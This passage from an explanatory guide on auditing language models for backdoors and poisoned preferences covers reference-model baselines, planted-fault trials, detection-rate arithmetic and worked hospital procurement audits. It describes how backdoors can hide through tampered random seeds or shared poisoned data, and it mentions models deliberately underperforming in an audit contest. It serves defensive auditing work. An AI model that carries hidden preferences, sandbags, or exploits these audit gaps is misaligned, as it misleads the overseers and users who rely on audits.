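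A verified training record doesn't rule out this backdoor, because the company follows the declared procedure on the declared data. An exact repeat with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The auditor therefore has to check where the numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply them, that the developer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. For example, a developer and an auditor could each choose a long secret number and publish its hash, then reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed. Neither could steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. If training has already finished, the auditor can train references with fresh random numbers, but those references will be less like the suspect.

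Ordinary data poisoning can't hide a trigger this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved this for attacks in which the trigger's secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If those labels can teach the model to recognize triggers, anyone with as many labelled examples can train another model to recognize them too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The auditor still has to find examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof doesn't cover direct edits to the weights, tampering with random numbers, or training text that an attacker has optimized for the secret rule.

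### Checking the family tree

Before relying on a reference, the auditor can look for possible shared faults in four steps:

1. Draw a family tree for the suspect and each candidate reference, listing their data sources, ancestor models, teacher models, training tools and the people who could have altered any of these.
2. Mark everything that a candidate shares with the suspect.
3. Look for another reference that lacks those links.
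4. Plant a known fault and check whether the comparison finds it.

Suppose the hospital auditor draws these family trees:

| | Suspect | Suspect's base model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Through its base | Collected in 2025 | Collected in 2025, many of the same sites |
| Ancestor | Public base model | None | None |
| Teacher | Model T | None | Model T |
| Training tools | Framework A | Framework A | Framework B |
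| People | Vendor's staff and a data contractor | Base developer's staff | Rival's staff and the same contractor |

Comparing the suspect with its base could reveal a fault that came from Model T or the contractor, because the base had no contact with either. The rival's model might have the same fault, but it could help reveal a fault that Framework A put into both the suspect and its base. Neither reference would reveal poison from web pages that both developers collected, so the auditor also needs an older model, trained before those pages appeared.

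Real family trees will have gaps, because many developers don't publish their data sources or name their teacher models. The auditor should treat each gap as a possible link between the suspect and the reference. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. That helps if one developer is compromised, but not if all the developers trained their models on the same poisoned pages.

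To test the comparison, a colleague can fine-tune a copy of the suspect to prefer an invented supplier without telling the auditor. If the auditor's comparison misses this preference, it could easily miss a real one. The colleague then plants the same preference in a copy of the reference. Comparing the two altered copies should now miss the preference, but comparing the altered suspect with the more independent reference should still find it. If that comparison also misses it, the extra reference gives little protection against this kind of shared fault.

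One success isn't enough, since even a comparison that finds ten planted faults out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as about 74% for such faults (0.74¹⁰ is about 5%). The colleague should also plant the faults in different ways and mix some of them with plenty of ordinary training data, because faults introduced by narrow fine-tuning are often unusually easy to find. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for data filters, in which developers plant known malicious samples and check that the filter catches them.

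### What independence costs

An independent reference usually differs from the suspect in more ways, so it is harder to tell whether a difference is suspicious. Suppose five unrelated public models name the hospital's favoured supplier in 4%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 25% of answers. Their average is 13% and their standard deviation is about 7.8 points, so the suspect's 30% is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The same 30% was more than six standard deviations above the average for the closest reference pool described earlier, which was fine-tuned from the suspect's own base.

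It therefore makes sense to use a close reference to find what changed, and distant ones to check behaviour that the suspect and the close reference share. If the suspect and its base both name the firm in 30% of answers but the five unrelated models average 13%, the auditor has a reason to examine the base's training data.

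## Choosing and combining baselines in a worked audit

An auditor rarely has the time or money to try every baseline. Three facts rule out most of them: who may have tampered with the suspect model, what access the auditor has, and what the developer prepared before training. The auditor can proceed in this order:

1. List everyone who might have tampered with the suspect, and cross out every reference they could have altered. If the likely culprit is a data contractor, the developer's base model survives. If it is the company's leaders, only models that other people trained and files whose hashes outsiders recorded in time survive.
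2. Cross out whatever the available access doesn't allow. With answers alone, the auditor can compare the suspect with other chat models. Next-token scores allow Diff Mining, weights allow subtraction and adapted references, and the training data and recipe allow new reference models.
3. Find out what the developer recorded before training. Hashes lodged with an outsider make old checkpoints usable, and reproducible software makes an exact repeat possible.
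4. Have a colleague plant known faults in copies of the suspect, and count how many the planned comparison finds.
5. Compare the suspect with the closest remaining reference to look for changes.
6. Compare it with a second reference that, according to the family-tree check, shares as little as possible with the first.
7. Stop when tests have confirmed and explained a difference, when another reference would change the answer too little to matter, or when no trustworthy reference is left.

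Ease of access is a poor first criterion for choosing a reference, because the easiest one to get is often one that the culprit could have tampered with, such as a "base model" supplied by the vendor.

The table compares the options. Signatures, trusted hardware and proofs can show where a reference model came from, but they aren't reference models themselves. The figures come from very different experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

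| Baseline | Access needed | Added cost to developer | Cost to auditor | Largest demonstration | Culprit it fails against | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published base model | Both models' weights or full next-token scores | None | One pass of ordinary text through both models | 70 billion weights | Anyone who tampered with the base | Suspect and base behave alike, but unrelated models don't |
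| Checkpoints in escrow | The files, or chat access to them | About $10,600 a year for 64 full checkpoints of a trillion-weight model | Six tests to locate a change among 64 | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | Anyone who acted before the first deposit, or a developer with a hidden branch | The earliest usable checkpoint has the fault, or a deposit is missing |
| Checked training record | Starting weights, finished model, declared data and the record | Up to 19% more training time | Reading the record, with no retraining | 2 billion weights | Anyone who poisoned the declared data | The record passes but the model misbehaves |
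| Exact repeat | All data, code and starting weights | Training about five times slower | Up to the whole run again | 1.6 billion weights | Anyone who poisoned the declared data, starting weights or software | The repeat matches and has the same fault |
| Signatures and trusted hardware | Signed records and the chip maker's certificates | Under 0.4 seconds per signed record, or 11–36% for repeating a sample of the work | Checking signatures and hashes | Fine-tuning at 14 billion weights | A signer who lies, or an owner who can open the machines | A signature is missing or too recent |
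| Zero-knowledge proofs | Commitments and proofs | 327 seconds per LoRA update at 13 billion weights | Under a second per proof, where reported | Single updates at 13 billion weights | Anyone who poisoned the committed data | The proof is valid but the model misbehaves |
| New reference models | Training data and recipe | Only handing these over | About $240,000 for 28 fine-tuned models of 8 billion weights | Small image classifiers | Anyone who poisoned the data | The new models have the fault too, or differ widely from each other |
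| Adapted public model | The suspect's weights | None | A short fine-tuning run | 9 billion weights | Anyone who poisoned text that both models read | Different prompts rank highest each time |
| Other released models, compared by their answers | Chat access to each | None | The price of a few thousand answers | Two releases of Google's Gemini | Anyone who poisoned widely used web pages or a shared teacher | The other models disagree widely with each other |

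### What a clean comparison is worth

Suppose another hospital group wants an audit before it lets a model choose suppliers. Nobody has noticed anything wrong, and the auditor puts the chance of a hidden fault at 5%. If the reference is clean, the comparison has an 80% chance of finding a fault. There is a 30% chance that the reference shares the fault, in which case the comparison always misses it. Assume for now that there are no false alarms. The chance of missing a fault is then

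m = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would have a fault, and the comparison would find 280 of them. That leaves 9,720 models with a clean result, of which 220 have a fault, or about 2.3%. In general, if p is the chance before the comparison,

chance after a clean result = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If the auditor adds a second reference of independent origin and again finds nothing, m falls to 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.194 and the chance of a fault to about 1.0%. If the second reference has the same ancestry as the first, either both share the fault or neither does:

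m = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.328

The chance then falls only to about 1.7%. More references from the same family could not bring it below about 1.6%, because the whole family might share the fault. A third independent reference would bring it to about 0.4%.

These figures also assume that the comparisons miss faults independently. If the auditor uses the same method and prompts each time, both comparisons may miss the same fault. In the extreme case, where the method works either with every clean reference or with none, a second reference leaves 1.4% if it is independent and the original 2.3% if it has the same ancestry. It is therefore worth changing the method and prompts along with the reference.

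The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | One reference | Two, independent | Two, same ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Initial chance of a fault 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Initial chance of a fault 20% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Detection rate 58% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Detection rate 35.5% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Chance of a shared fault 10% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
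| Chance of a shared fault 60% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The two lower detection rates are the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on AuditBench for their best tool and for chat alone. Neither method used a reference, so the rates are only stand-ins, but 80% seems optimistic by comparison. The best tool did exceed 80% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, which were the easiest to audit. Kocher and colleagues cite a harder contest, in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. When detection is that poor, the independence of the second reference hardly matters, because the comparison misses most faults anyway.

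False alarms also matter. Khilar set the threshold for a backdoor alarm at the highest score among clean models reserved for this purpose, and two of six other clean models exceeded it. Both had trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Khilar scaled every model's changes to a typical size, both false alarms disappeared, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. But even with no false alarms in six models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 39%.

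Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being faulty before testing, and the auditor's comparison raises an alarm for 56% of faulty models and a third of clean ones. An alarm then raises the chance of a fault to only about 8%. A result with no alarm lowers it to 3.4%, compared with 2.3% if clean models never triggered alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm would raise the chance of a fault to about 37%, which would justify more tests but not an accusation.

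### First version: a vendor's fine-tune of a public model

The hospital group is buying a fine-tuned copy of a public model with 70 billion weights. The vendor provides the copy's weights and training settings. The people most likely to have tampered with the copy are the vendor's staff and data contractors. None of them could alter the public model, which outsiders had hashed before the vendor started work.

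The auditor first confirms that the file matches the one on the vendor's servers, downloads the base model from its original publisher and runs an ancestry test on the pair. The auditor then runs Diff Mining, which Kocher and colleagues recommend as one of the first steps in any audit. Diff Mining can miss a backdoor designed to evade it, so the auditor also subtracts one model's weights from the other's.

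To learn which changes are normal, the auditor fine-tunes the base five times on the hospital group's purchasing records. These runs use the vendor's settings because a different learning rate could cause false alarms like Khilar's. Suppose the comparison highlights medical terms and a formal writing style, and all five clean models show the same changes. The auditor then asks the suspect, its base and an unrelated public model 1,000 purchasing questions, and no supplier stands out.

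With the assumptions above, the chance of a fault is now about 1.0%. A third independent reference would lower it by only about 0.6 points, and the hospital group decides to stop there. The finding reads:

> We compared the vendor's model with the public model it came from and with one unrelated model. We found no hidden preference for any supplier. In a trial, the same comparisons found 8 of the 10 preferences a colleague had planted. They could miss a preference that appears only after an unusual phrase, and they would miss any fault that all three models share.

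The finding gives the trial result as 8 out of 10 because "80% effective" would sound too precise. A comparison that finds 8 of 10 planted faults could have a true detection rate as low as about 49%, which would make the chance of a fault 2.2% instead of 1.0%.

### Second version: a frontier developer with stored checkpoints

The hospital group now wants to use a leading AI company's own model, which has no public base model. During fine-tuning, the company deposited 64 checkpoints and sent each one's hash to an outside body at the time. It also deposited the pre-trained model. The auditor suspects an employee or contractor, not the company's leaders.

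The audit takes several months and resembles the second of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. At that level, auditors see samples of the training logs and part of the training data, interview staff, and use statistical tests to check that the model they examine is the deployed one.

The auditor first checks that no deposit is missing and that the last one matches the released model. Diff Mining on the pre-trained and released models puts the name of an invented firm, Calder Medical, near the top of its list. The released model recommends Calder in 26% of answers to purchasing questions, compared with 9% for the earliest checkpoint that can answer them. The auditor repeatedly halves the range of checkpoints and traces the jump to between checkpoints 51 and 52, when the company added a batch of data from a contractor.

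The auditor then repeats the training from checkpoint 51 without that batch, putting harmless examples in its place, and the new model recommends Calder in 10% of answers. A control model, in which the auditor replaced the same number of ordinary examples, recommends it in 25%. The cause is now clear enough to stop investigating this preference. The auditor still follows up the other leads, because somebody who planted one fault may have planted another. The finding reads:

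> Between checkpoints 51 and 52, training sharply increased how often the model recommends Calder Medical. The increase almost disappeared when we repeated the training without one contractor's data. We do not know whether anyone intended the increase.

If the earliest usable checkpoint had also recommended Calder in 26% of answers, the auditor would have had to compare the model with other developers' models and examine the pre-training data. If the company's leaders were possible culprits, the auditor would also need to replay stretches of training between deposits and use an outside model.

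### Third version: a foreign developer that doesn't cooperate

This time the developer is abroad. It has published the weights of a 200-billion-parameter model but no training data, checkpoints or base model, and it ignores the auditor's letters. Anyone at the company could be the culprit, perhaps with a government's help. The hospital group can at least run the published file on its own servers, so it knows which model it is using.

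The auditor first runs ancestry tests against well-known public models. A match would provide a base from another company and make the audit much like the first version. If there is no match, the auditor scans for memorized triggers, then adapts two public models from different developers to imitate the suspect and looks for subjects that rank highly with both. Haselhorst and colleagues say they have no evidence about how this works on models much larger than 9 billion weights, so the trial with planted faults is especially important here. Suppose the audit detects only 3 of the 10 planted faults.

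The auditor can also compare answers from the developer's successive releases without the developer's help. Kempf and colleagues used this method to find previously undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model. A crosscoder might provide more leads to test.

Suppose political subjects from the developer's home country stand out with both adapted models, but suppliers don't. The auditor needs a control to tell whether such political subjects stand out in any chat model. Haselhorst and colleagues included one in their study of possible censorship in Chinese models. They also compared the raw and chat versions of Llama 2, and Chinese politics did not stand out in that comparison. This suggests that the difference came from the Chinese models' own later training, but they note that it can't establish that anyone intended it.

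With a detection rate of 30%, two clean results from independent references lower the chance of a hidden fault from 5% to only 3.2%. The developer's silence also counts. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If developers with something to hide are twice as likely to refuse as honest ones, the refusal raises the initial 5% to 9.5%, and the two comparisons bring it back down to only 6.2%. The auditor ends up more suspicious than at the start. Another reference of the same kind would help little, so the auditor stops and reports:

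> We cannot give assurance that this model is free of hidden preferences. The developer did not respond to our requests for training data and earlier versions. Our comparisons found no preference for any supplier, but in a trial they detected only 3 of 10 planted preferences. We advise against letting the model choose suppliers without a separate check.

If the developer offered the model only as an online service, the evidence would be even weaker, because the auditor would have little more than the model's answers.

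### What to record before the next training run

Most of the evidence missing from the third audit is cheap to preserve while training is under way and impossible to recreate afterwards. A developer can prepare for its own future auditors as follows, starting with the cheapest step:

1. Hash the datasets, training scripts, starting weights and every release, and send the hashes to an outside body the same day. This costs almost nothing.
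2. Write down the model's family tree. This takes some staff time.
3. Keep the full training record, which Seddik and colleagues list as the training data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The first three take little storage compared with the checkpoints.
4. Store the checkpoints, including the starting point and the last one before each new source of data. For a very large model, archiving them costs thousands of dollars a year.
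5. Fine-tune a few extra copies with different random seeds, to show how much honest runs vary. At 8 billion weights, each might cost about $8,600.
6. Run a record keeper that checks random training steps. If the 19% slowdown measured on small models also applied to a $100 million run, it would add about $19 million.
7. Use bitwise reproducible software. With the slowdown that Donaghy and colleagues measured for OPEN-1B, the same run would cost about $420 million more, so for now this makes sense mainly for fine-tuning.

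Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also recommends tamper-proof tracking of all training data and measures to stop anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt.

### How to state the baseline in the audit report

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, along with anything the auditors had to leave out and why. An audit that relies on a reference model should also state:

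- the hash and source of the suspect and each reference, and when an outsider first recorded each hash
- who could have altered each reference, and what it shares or may share with the suspect
- which comparisons the auditor ran, on which prompts and with what access
- how many planted faults the comparisons found, and how many clean models they wrongly flagged, out of how many tested
- which kinds of fault the comparisons could not have found.

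The auditor should choose the questions and thresholds before seeing the results, and explain how the thresholds balance missed backdoors against false accusations. Berta and colleagues treat the two as equally bad, but note that an authority could weigh them differently. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, and the auditor should record the company's objections.

The conclusion should be no broader than the work behind it. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for their lowest level begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which shows readers how long the auditors looked and what access they had. The auditors should also name the model version and settings the report covers, and say which changes would mean its conclusions no longer apply. If the vendor fine-tunes the model again a week later, the hospital group needs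 at least a new comparison between the audited version and the updated one.
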